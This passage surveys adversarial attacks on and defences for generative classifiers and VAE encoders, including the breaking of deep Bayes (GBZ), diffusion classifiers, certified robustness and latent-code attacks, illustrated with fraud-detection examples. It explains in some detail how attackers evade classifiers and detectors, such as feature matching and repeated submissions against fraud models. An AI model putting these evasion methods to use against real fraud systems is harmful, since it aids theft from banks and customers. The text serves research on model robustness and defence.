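Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry broke GBZ in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, along with the twelve other published defences they examined. They used Li and colleagues' code and trained models, and assumed an attacker with full access to both. On MNIST, they let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they attacked the ten-class version that takes VGG16 features as input, with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. They tested only one of the three rejection rules, KL detection, which they considered the best.

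The original results already suggested that the attacks were weak. Accuracy on MNIST stayed well above zero even with a perturbation limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the digit.

### Noise in the class score

For each candidate label y, GBZ draws ten codes from its encoder. In the released code, each latent code z gets a score with four terms:

score(z, y) = −‖x − x̂‖² − CE(ŷ, y) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, y)

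Here x̂ is one decoder's reconstruction of the input from z, and ŷ is the label probabilities that a second decoder computes from z. The label cross-entropy, CE(ŷ, y), is the negative logarithm of the probability that ŷ gives to label y. The last two terms are the log-densities of z under the prior and under the encoder. GBZ uses importance sampling to combine the ten scores into the logit for y.

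An attack on the final output has to work through three networks and four terms, with new random codes at every step. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some of the terms mattered more than others, and that attacking just one might be easier and still be enough.

Their first attempts, which used more PGD steps and more random codes, achieved little. They then tried a cruder attack that added random perturbations to each image and restarted many times. After a few thousand trials, it had reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. SPSA, the more sophisticated gradient-free attack in the original evaluation, had left GBZ with 79.0% accuracy under the same pixel limit.

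The random attack worked because the scores varied so much from one draw of codes to the next that GBZ misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. If an image is misclassified 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A fraud detector with this flaw would sometimes pass a payment that it had just flagged. Drawing more codes reduces this variation but requires more computation for every prediction.

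### One term decides the label

Tramèr and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that would survive this randomness, so they compared the four terms for the true class with those for other classes. Only the label cross-entropy differed much between classes, probably because GBZ's decoder rebuilds the input without receiving the label, and codes drawn for different labels can produce similar copies. In practice, GBZ chose labels much as an ordinary classifier on a latent code would.

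A two-class fraud example with invented figures and equal priors shows the consequence. For simplicity, each label has a single code, and the table sums the three terms other than the label term.

| | Other three terms | Label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, before the attack | −40.0 | −0.1 | −40.1 |
| Genuine, before the attack | −40.3 | −3.0 | −43.3 |
| Fraud, after the attack | −40.0 | −3.0 | −43.0 |
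| Genuine, after the attack | −40.3 | −0.1 | −40.4 |

Before the attack, fraud leads by 3.2, so p(fraud) = 1/(1 + e^−3.2) = 0.96. Swapping the two label terms puts genuine ahead by 2.6, and p(fraud) falls to 0.07. The reconstruction has not changed and still favours fraud by 0.3, but the label terms now favour genuine by 2.9. The total for the predicted label has moved only from −40.1 to −40.4, so a rule that rejects improbable pairs of input and label would have little to detect.

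Tramèr and colleagues broke the deep Bayes classifier with ordinary PGD, which they used to raise the label cross-entropy for the true class. Because the classifier draws random codes, they averaged over 100 codes per label while building the attack, then tested the result on the original classifier with ten. This averaging is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), a standard way to attack a randomised model by following its average gradient. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

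### Matching the features of a clean image

The attack on the label term was not designed to evade the detector, yet KL detection caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. This fits the invented example, where, if genuine payments average (0.99, 0.01), the attacked payment's output of (0.93, 0.07) diverges from that average by only about 0.04.

Tramèr and colleagues then looked for an attack that would fool the classifier and detector together. Minimising the KL divergence directly did not work, and it was slow because the divergence involves the scores of all classes. They had more success with feature matching, which picks a clean image from another class and alters the input until its internal representation resembles the clean image's. Matching the outputs of the label decoder fooled the classifier and detector together 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

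A simpler version raised this to 100%. Let v(x) be the VGG16 features of image x, and let x_t be a clean image from another class. The attack finds a small change to x that minimises

‖v(x′) − v(x_t)‖²

The generative classifier receives only the features v(x′), not the pixels. If these features match those of a normal image of the wrong class, the classifier's scores have the same distribution as for that image, and so does any statistic that a detector computes from the scores. The altered image's features lie among those of real images, even if the image itself lies off the manifold of natural images. The same reasoning applies to marginal and logit detection on the CIFAR-10 model, although Tramèr and colleagues did not test them.

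On MNIST, where GBZ takes pixels directly, each resulting adversarial example had about a 90% chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector on any attempt. The remaining failures may have been noise, since GBZ also misclassified up to 10% of clean images. To check, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed for the codes, which did not affect the model's accuracy. They then ran PGD on the label term, stopping as soon as the image also passed the detector, and the attack succeeded every time.

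The new attack on MNIST did not target logit detection, which had caught more than 90% of successful PGD attacks on the generative models at this pixel limit. Large pixel changes tend to raise the reconstruction error, even if that error hardly affects the choice between labels. GBZ with KL detection is broken on both data sets, but an attack on logit detection for digits would have to be evaluated separately.

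### Where the argument against gradient masking failed

Li and colleagues had judged gradient masking unlikely because SPSA and substitute-model attacks were less effective than PGD. They wrongly assumed that these alternatives were strong enough to expose masking. Random restarts, which also avoid the gradient, reduced accuracy far more than SPSA had.

Discussing another defence, Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks transferred from substitute models typically succeed less than half of the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. GBZ's accuracy under the original PGD at this limit was about 30%, so transferred attacks are a weak check on it.

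The gradient of the full score mixed a useful part with sampling noise and with three terms that barely affected the label. Whether or not this counts as gradient masking, standard PGD missed many adversarial inputs.

### Other VAE classifiers

Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, tested a related design with the same generative structure as GBZ. A β-variational classifier trains an encoder, a decoder and a small classification network together, by maximising

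E_q[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z)] − β |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The constant C sets how much information the code may carry about the input, and a large β, usually around 1,000, keeps the KL term close to C. Because the encoder does not take the label as input, the codes are the same for every label. For a given code, the reconstruction, prior and encoder terms therefore have no influence on which label is chosen, whereas in GBZ they had little.

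The experiments used 40-step white-box PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Changing C did not reliably improve robustness, and neither did an ℓ1 penalty that pushes the classification network to rely on fewer coordinates of the code. In the runs with that penalty, the best MNIST model's accuracy fell from 94.0% on clean images to 13.6% under attack with a pixel limit of 0.075. The best accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under attack was 26.0%, with a smaller limit of 0.025.

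Maggipinto and colleagues also examined the decoder's reconstructions of attacked images. When an attack made the classifier mistake a 0 for a 6, the decoder produced something like a 6. The input still looked like a 0, so the reconstruction error was large, and a logistic classifier could use that error to separate attacked images from clean ones. For the penalised models, this detector was right about 95% to 99% of the time on MNIST and 64% to 85% on Fashion-MNIST. However, the attack was not designed to keep the reconstruction error low, and even a 5% error rate would give a bank far too many false alarms.

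A newer design returns to VGG features. In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) train a VAE-based classifier on both the original image and its VGG features. An extra latent variable represents adversarial perturbations, though they train the model only on clean data. They report accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1, and attribute the model's advantage partly to its causal structure.

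The evaluation used FGSM and 30-step PGD, but no attack designed for this model. It also treated GBZ on VGG features as a robust baseline, four years after Tramèr and colleagues had broken it. Matching the VGG features alone might not defeat the new model, because the model also scores the original image. But an attacker could start by measuring which parts of the score affect the label, as with GBZ. Until someone does this, the reported accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

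### Diffusion models as classifiers

Much of the recent work on generative classifiers replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Training adds Gaussian noise n to an image at a random level t and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy image x_t. If the network also receives the label y, its prediction n̂ gives a lower bound on the class likelihood:

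log p(x|y) ≥ −E[w_t ‖n̂(x_t, t, y) − n‖²] + constant

The weight w_t depends on the noise level. A diffusion classifier computes this error for every label and, with equal priors, picks the label with the smallest error. It uses Bayes' rule and an ELBO as deep Bayes does, but in a diffusion classifier the label affects the noise prediction itself, so there is no separate label term for an attacker to isolate.

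Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested the approach on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried purification, which means changing an input before classification to remove a possible attack. Their method, likelihood maximisation, takes five gradient steps to raise the input's likelihood and changes no pixel by more than 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, adapted here to follow gradients through each defence. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 or, in the last column, make a total change of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

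| Classifier | Clean | Per-pixel limit | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Purification, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Purification, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary classifier with adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
| JEM (energy-based generative classifier) | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
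| SBGC (score-based generative classifier) | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and the version in the table was trained against the per-pixel attack. SBGC, which also uses Bayes' rule with class likelihoods, has the best clean accuracy in the table but resists neither attack, so modelling how each class produces images is not enough for robustness.

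Purification accounts for much of the headline figure of 75.7%. Under the per-pixel attack, purification with an ordinary classifier already achieves 71.7%, and switching to the diffusion classifier adds four points. The diffusion classifier on its own achieves 35.9%. On its own, it does better against the attack that limits the total change, where it beats the adversarially trained network.

This makes it important to attack the purification step well. An exact gradient through purification requires second derivatives, which take too much memory with five purification steps. Chen and colleagues instead used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the defence as normal but substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients, in this case the identity function, as if purification left the image unchanged. With a single purification step, where they could use both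 methods, accuracy was 69.5% with the exact gradient and 69.9% with BPDA. They also tried an attack that kept the diffusion error low so that purification would have less to correct, but it was no stronger than BPDA. The gradients varied little between random draws, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%.

These checks are much better than those for deep Bayes, but a close match at one step does not guarantee a close match at five. Earlier purification defences give reason for caution. Chen and colleagues themselves reduced the robust accuracy of one well-known example, DiffPure, from a reported 71.3% to 44.5% by using exact gradients and averaging over its randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a further drop to 16.8% for diffusion-based purification when the evaluation controls for randomness.

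Under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, the plain diffusion classifier kept exactly its clean accuracy of 93.55%. Four of the five adversarially trained models compared with it fell to about 5% or less, while the fifth, which used perceptual adversarial training, kept 39.65%. The diffusion classifier's unchanged accuracy may mean that it is very robust to such distortions, or that the attack is badly suited to it.

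Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for optimism with an optimal diffusion classifier that reached 100% accuracy under both AutoAttack settings. But this model minimizes error over the training and test images together. It classifies an input by its distance from known images of each class, including the clean version of the image under attack. The 100% figure therefore describes a model that already contains the test data, whereas a fraud detector has no such record of the payment that a thief is about to alter.

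### Certified robustness

A classifier that withstands the attacks it was tested on may still fail against a new one, whereas a certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated distance will succeed. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first bounds how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change as its input changes. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every image. The average certified radius was only 0.156 in Euclidean distance, and the method could never certify more than 0.39.

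To get larger radii, they used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that wins most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has probability at least p_A, and every other class has probability at most p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a standard normal quantile. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 0.41. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence rather than complete certainty.

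Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Chen and colleagues therefore derived new lower bounds for the likelihood of noisy inputs, which let one existing diffusion model classify them. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the best version classified 82.2% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. Clean accuracy was 91.2%. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0.

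These radii do not cover the usual per-pixel attack, which can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 by changing each of its 3,072 values by 8/255. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, if one knows only the class probabilities under Gaussian noise, the set of changes one can certify is exactly a Euclidean ball. A Euclidean ball suits payment data poorly because a thief may multiply the amount by ten while leaving the card type unchanged. Gaussian noise is also a poor fit, since adding it to a card type produces a meaningless value.

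### Computing cost and distribution shift

The certificates also require a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues report 10⁸ to 10⁹ network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. The settings they list (10,000 noisy copies, 100 or 1,000 noise levels and ten classes) give a total ten times smaller, but even 10⁷ evaluations is far too many for a payment decision made in about a hundred milliseconds.

Classification without a certificate takes less computation, but still a lot. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* compares a diffusion classifier with a visual autoregressive model, which turns an image into discrete tokens and predicts them from coarse to fine. The likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities, so the model can compute it in one pass per class, without an ELBO. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the improved autoregressive classifier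 needed about 4,650 billion operations per image, 89 times fewer than the diffusion classifier. Its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for the diffusion classifier and 91.9% for ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier that needed 4.1 billion operations.

A payment model would need only two class likelihoods and could use a much smaller network, so these computing demands do not rule out a diffusion classifier for fraud. Evaluating fewer noise levels would reduce the computation further, but in their 2023 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that this sharply reduced accuracy under attack while barely affecting clean accuracy. A bank that checked only ordinary detection performance would therefore miss the loss of robustness.

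The autoregressive study measured robustness to distribution shift, not resistance to attack. Under distribution shift, the test data differ from the training data, but nobody has searched for inputs that defeat the model. The change in French card payments between 2018 and 2020 is an example. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the diffusion classifier scored 53.7%, ResNet-50 45.5% and the improved autoregressive classifier 34.0%. The paper suggests the diffusion model's advantage probably comes from training on noisy images, since the other generative classifiers did not share it.

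One of its observations is relevant to attacks. Adding slight noise to an image's internal features changed 69% of the image's tokens and noticeably shifted the estimated likelihood, even though the resulting picture was nearly indistinguishable from the original. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy versions improved clean accuracy. An attacker might be able to exploit this sensitivity, but the main experiments did not include attacks that limit the size of the change.

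*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise reports that generative classifiers have advantages on realistic distribution-shift benchmarks, but describes the computation they need for inference, especially the diffusion-based ones, as "currently impractically high". Its results concern models that rely on misleading patterns in their training data. A bank might value a classifier that avoids this as customers' habits change, but the results are not evidence that it would resist a thief who can query or copy it.

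Adversarial training remains the main method for making classifiers resistant to attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, rely on it. The paper uses diffusion models during training to generate extra images and to guide the classifier's internal features, and reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so prediction takes no more computation than before. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the fixed features of an existing diffusion model. These classifiers gain some robustness with little computation, but their clean accuracy and their accuracy under attack remain below those of the best adversarially trained networks.

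## Attacks on the encoder and the latent code, and ways to make encoders stable

Deep Bayes scores each label with both its encoder and decoder, but other systems use the output of only one. A classifier or clustering method may take the latent code as input, or a later model may receive the decoder's reconstruction instead of the original record. Most attacks on such systems target the encoder, because a change in the latent code affects every later step.

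### Three objectives for the attacker

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker persuades the sender to encode a slightly altered image, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a different image. The attacker has a copy of the model and can change every pixel. All three of their attacks choose the change δ to minimise a loss plus a penalty on the size of δ, but each uses a different loss.

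In the classifier attack, the attacker freezes the trained encoder, trains a classifier on its latent codes, and alters the input until that classifier predicts the target class. This attack applies to fraud detectors that classify the latent code, such as Giusti and colleagues' system, whose classifier receives only the encoder's mean.

The VAE-loss attack uses the model's training loss, but its reconstruction term compares the decoder's output with the reconstruction of a target image instead of with the altered input. The attack threatens systems that clean or compress records with a VAE before another model scores them. It is poorly suited to evading a detector that scores reconstruction error, because the altered record still resembles the original while its reconstruction resembles the target, which increases the error.

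The latent attack matches the code of a chosen target x_t. With squared Euclidean distances, it solves

min over δ of ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x_t)‖² + λ‖δ‖²

where λ sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. This requires the encoder but no labels, classifier or decoder. It threatens any system whose later steps read only the code, including a nearest-neighbour search for similar past frauds. If the codes match exactly, those steps cannot tell the two records apart, just as deep Bayes could not separate images with matching VGG16 features.

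Suppose an encoder turns two scaled features into the code 2x₁ + x₂, and the attacker can change only x₁. A fraud at (2, 1) has the code 5, and a genuine payment at (0.5, 0.5) has the code 1.5. With λ = 0, the attack lowers x₁ by 1.75 and the codes match, although the records still differ. With λ = 1, the attack is penalized for the size of the change, so it lowers x₁ by only 1.4 and leaves a gap of 0.7 between the codes. For a card thief, a requirement that the record be feasible would usually replace this penalty.

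Kos and colleagues report results mainly for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a discriminator. On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled the latent classifier every time, but many of the altered digits did not decode to the target digit. Those cases count as failures if the aim is to change what the receiver sees, but a fraud system that acts on the classifier's output would still have been wrong in all of them.

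Which attack worked best depended on the dataset. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 images altered by the latent attack decoded to a convincing zero, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack, and no setting of the classifier attack worked well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the VAE-loss attack did slightly better than the latent attack. The VAE-loss attack was also the slowest, taking 734 seconds per 1,000 MNIST examples against 236 for the latent attack, because it runs the decoder at every step.

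### How much distortion the early attacks needed

*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) independently attacked latent codes on MNIST and SVHN, also with full access to the model. The attack minimised the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the altered image and the target. If both distributions are Gaussian, with means μ and μ_t and the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, this divergence is ‖μ − μ_t‖²/(2σ²), which is again a squared distance, now scaled by the encoder's variance.

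The experiment used 25 pairs of images and 100 different penalties on the size of the change. The reconstruction moved closer to the target roughly in proportion to the distortion until the latent codes matched, after which more distortion brought it no closer. Distortions of the size that fool image classifiers left the reconstruction almost unchanged. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models.

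Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality inside classifiers. The logits moved steadily as the distortion grew, and the softmax turned this into a sudden jump in probability. A fraud decision has a similar jump at its threshold, so an attacker only has to move the code far enough toward the target to change the decision.

When they attacked the decoder's output directly, they only blurred it, but Kos and colleagues had considerable success with a similar objective. The failure of such an attack may therefore be due more to the optimisation than to the model's robustness.

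Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared architectures more systematically. For each pair of images, they plotted the remaining distance to the target against the distortion of the input and measured the area under the curve, on a scale where 100 is the most resistant. They tested a fully connected VAE, a convolutional VAE, and DRAW, which builds an image over several steps and can use attention to focus on a small window at each step. The table averages the results over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, again under white-box attack.

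| Model | Attack on latent code | Attack on output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both the repeated steps and the attention helped. However, without attention, 16 steps raised resistance to the latent attack from 19 to 75 but did not raise resistance to the output attack. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the full DRAW model's resistance is at most 47. Its attention window also relies on the spatial layout of an image, which a payment record lacks.

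### Changing the code inside the system

In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) studied an attacker who alters the code between the encoder and the decoder and leaves the input unchanged. The attacker adds the same vector Δz to every code to be moved from one class to the other, and finds Δz by minimising a classifier's loss for the opposite label plus a penalty on the size of Δz. The attacker needs the codes and the classifier's output, but not the VAE's parameters.

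On CelebA, the attack switched faces between smiling and not smiling. One version targeted a VAE that was already trained, so it did not poison the training, despite the paper's title. A separate classifier gave the faces changed to smiling an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for ordinary reconstructions of smiling faces. For faces changed to not smiling, the figures were 0.95 and 0.85. The attack worked, but the unusually high confidence might reveal it. Two other versions learned Δz while the VAE was training and had similar success.

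Creswell and colleagues say that a single vector can work for so many inputs because the latent space is nearly linear. A fraud classifier with one prototype per class would be an easy target, since adding the vector from the fraud prototype to the genuine one would move most fraud codes towards the genuine prototype. But a thief at a payment terminal cannot access the code. The attack requires an insider or a break-in to the service that stores or transmits the codes, and a bank could counter it by authenticating the codes cryptographically. An insider with this much access might find it easier to change the final score.

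*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) also assumes access to the codes. Its attacks search for a nearby code that ruins the decoder's output, and it proposes adversarial training in the latent space as a defence. This might make the decoder more stable, but it would not stop an altered record from producing a misleading code.

### Why small changes move the code

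A common measure of an encoder's stability is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every record x and change δ. To move a code by a distance D, an attacker must change the record by at least D/L. If L = 20, a change of length 0.1 might move the code by as much as 2, though for most records and directions it will move it less.

The local version replaces L with the encoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each feature. For a small change δ, the code moves by about Jδ. With payments, only the features the attacker can influence count. In the earlier example of customer 0, raising the amount by 1 also raised the 1-day, 7-day and 30-day averages by 1/9, 1/31 and 1/91. The code's total sensitivity to the amount is therefore its derivative with respect to the amount, plus its derivatives with respect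 to the three averages multiplied by 1/9, 1/31 and 1/91 respectively.

Reducing L helps only if it reduces the effect of the attacker's changes by more than it reduces the distance between fraudulent and genuine codes. Halving every code, for example, halves L but also halves that distance, so the attacker's task is unchanged.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, explain how noise in the encoder can help against attacks. An encoder with almost no noise can act like a lookup table, giving similar codes to very different inputs as long as the decoder can tell them apart. Training such an encoder does not directly push neighbouring codes to have similar meanings, and it leaves gaps between codes where an attacker can search. If the encoder adds noise, the decoder receives a slightly different code each time for the same input and must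 produce much the same output for all of them, so similar codes have to represent similar inputs.

The weight on the KL term, β, controls much of this noise. In a β-VAE, training maximises E_q[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), and β = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, show that the best possible encoder for a given decoder is

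q(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β)

For example, suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the likelihood of a record, as a function of a one-number code, is a Gaussian centred at m with standard deviation 0.1. The encoder then has mean 0.99m and standard deviation 0.10 when β = 1, 0.91m and 0.30 when β = 10, and 0.50m and 0.71 when β = 100. As β increases, the mean responds less to changes in the record and the noise grows.

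At β = 100, however, the codes of two records are also only half as far apart as their likelihood peaks, and they have about seven times as much noise as at β = 1. This limits the attacker's influence, but it also leaves the classifier with less information. As β grows further, the encoder approaches the prior and gives every record nearly the same distribution of codes, so the codes are stable but useless for detecting fraud.

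### Smoother codes through training

Willetts and colleagues looked for a penalty that would degrade reconstructions less. They chose total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the encoder's output averaged over the data set. This term is zero when the coordinates of the code are independent, and the β-TCVAE puts extra weight on it alone. Researchers had introduced the β-TCVAE to obtain disentangled codes, in which each coordinate describes one aspect of the input, but Willetts and colleagues found that its robustness did not generally depend on better disentanglement.

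The Seatbelt-VAE adds several layers of latent codes. In the first attempt, the decoder received only the lowest layer, and the penalty did not improve robustness as it had in single-layer models, probably because an attacker needed to manipulate only that layer. The final design feeds every layer to the decoder.

Willetts and colleagues adapted the latent attack to match all layers at once, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer. They also attacked the output and tried a different distance between code distributions. On images of chairs and 3D faces, the largest penalties increased the attacker's remaining KL loss by a factor of about ten million, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image after the attack, a more tangible measure, only doubled.

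They also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the encoder with images from other classes as targets. On SVHN, the attack reduced accuracy from 72% to 15% for an ordinary VAE, from 69% to 46% for a β-TCVAE, and from 78% to 57% for a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 57% to 16%, from 49% to 26%, and from 48% to 39%, respectively. The Seatbelt-VAE was the most accurate under attack on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy without an attack was nine points lower than the ordinary VAE's.

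The original attacks on the Seatbelt-VAE matched a target's latent code and did not use the classifier's loss. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, attacked the classifier directly, on different data. When each MNIST pixel could change by at most 0.1, accuracy fell to 8% for an ordinary VAE and 5% for a β-TCVAE. They found no consistent benefit from the β-TCVAE's total-correlation penalty in single-layer models. The comparison did not include the Seatbelt-VAE, so the evidence for its advantage still comes from the original attacks.

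### Margins and certificates

An image classifier is robust at a point if its label stays the same for every change up to some size. This definition does not work for a VAE's reconstruction, which varies from one random code to the next and changes slightly with almost any change to the input. Camuto and colleagues therefore call a VAE r-robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the original one. The margin R is the size below which this holds for every change, and they derive

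R ≥ min σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here min σᵢ is the smallest standard deviation in the encoder's output, ‖J‖ is the overall size of the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r without an attack. If σ = 0.1, p = 0.95 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the margin is about 0.33. Doubling σ would double the margin if p did not change, but a larger σ lowers p. The bound becomes negative when p is below 0.5.

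The formula ignores higher-order terms and assumes that the attack affects only the encoder's mean. It also applies only after training, because J is unknown until then. To test it, Camuto and colleagues introduced a white-box "maximum damage" attack, which pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the original. On MNIST, raising β increased the encoder's noise, reduced its Jacobian and enlarged the measured margin, as the theory predicts. Directly penalising the Jacobian made the model worse at generating images, so they focused on the noise.

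Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, fix the margin before training. They give each network a chosen Lipschitz constant M. Each of its n layers uses weights that cannot stretch distances, multiplied by M^(1/n), and an activation function that only sorts values within groups. If the decoder has constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b and the encoder's noise vector σ is fixed, then no change shorter than

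√[(1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²] / b

can reduce the probability of staying within r to ε or less. Their experiments used r = 8 and ε = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, this formula gives a radius of 0.22 for a = b = 5, but only 0.05 for a = b = 10. (They also derive a second bound, which is sometimes larger.)

More noise shrinks this radius, whereas in the earlier work more noise was associated with larger margins. The results are compatible because noise during training can make the networks smoother, but once the Lipschitz constants are fixed, it only spreads out the reconstructions. In the experiments, the Lipschitz constants mattered much more than the noise.

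The tests used small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Barrett and colleagues estimated margins with maximum damage attacks, and every estimate exceeded the certified margin, often by a lot. Lipschitz constants between about five and ten were useful, since smaller ones spoiled the reconstructions and larger ones gave no more robustness than an ordinary VAE. The latent codes also spread far beyond the prior, but putting more weight on the KL term reduced the spread. A detector that scores the full ELBO would need this extra weight, because otherwise genuine records could receive poor scores.

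The certificate holds against adaptive attacks too, but it concerns the reconstruction and not a fraud decision. For a detector that uses reconstruction error, the triangle inequality provides a link. If x̂ is the copy of the original record and x̂′ the copy of the altered one, then

‖x + δ − x̂′‖ ≥ ‖x − x̂‖ − ‖δ‖ − ‖x̂ − x̂′‖

Suppose a fraud has an error of 12 and the attacker makes a change of length 0.2. If the copy stays within r = 8, the error cannot fall below 3.8, and any threshold under that value still catches the fraud. With ε = 0.5, though, the probability that the guarantee holds is only a little more than one half for each random draw. As with deep Bayes, repeated submissions would help the attacker, so a bank would want a much higher ε and have to accept a smaller radius.

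### Correcting the code at test time

Kuzina and colleagues correct the latent code after the encoder produces it, without changing the trained model. They reason that a small change in x can move the encoder's approximation q(z|x) far while barely moving the true posterior p(z|x). They prove that, for very small changes, the KL divergence between the true posteriors before and after the attack shrinks faster than the size of the change.

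The defence uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that follows gradients. It starts from the encoder's code for the altered input xᵃ and moves through the latent space with the energy

U(z) = −log p(xᵃ|z) − log p(z)

Each step gives the code a random push, follows the gradient of U for a short distance, and accepts or rejects the new position. Over many steps, the code tends to settle where it fits the input well and is probable under the prior.

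In the main tests, the attacker knew the encoder and a linear classifier on its codes, but did not know that the defender would apply HMC. The table shows classification accuracy without an attack and under a PGD attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1. Colour MNIST contains digits in seven colours.

| Task | VAE, clean | VAE, attacked | With HMC, clean | With HMC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
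| MNIST digits | 90% | 8% | 76% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 0% | 56% | 14% |
| Colour MNIST, digit | 100% | 4% | 42% | 16% |
| Colour MNIST, colour | 100% | 6% | 100% | 68% |

The method improved reconstructions of clean inputs but lowered clean classification accuracy on three of the four tasks, although the paper's abstract says it does not reduce performance on clean inputs. The classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, and HMC probably moves codes away from those positions. Retraining the classifier on corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

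Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and included the HMC step in the objective. They found this attack much harder to carry out, but they used only PGD and left more sophisticated adaptive methods to future work. The random chain makes gradients noisy, and ordinary PGD also failed to break deep Bayes when gradients were noisy. The proof covers only tiny changes, whereas a thief may alter a payment so much that even the exact posterior resembles that of a genuine one, which would leave HMC with nothing to correct. Their timing experiments used up to 1,000 steps, each needing gradients through the decoder, so the method would probably be too slow to run before authorisation. Some defences for one-class detectors also correct latent codes, but with simpler procedures.

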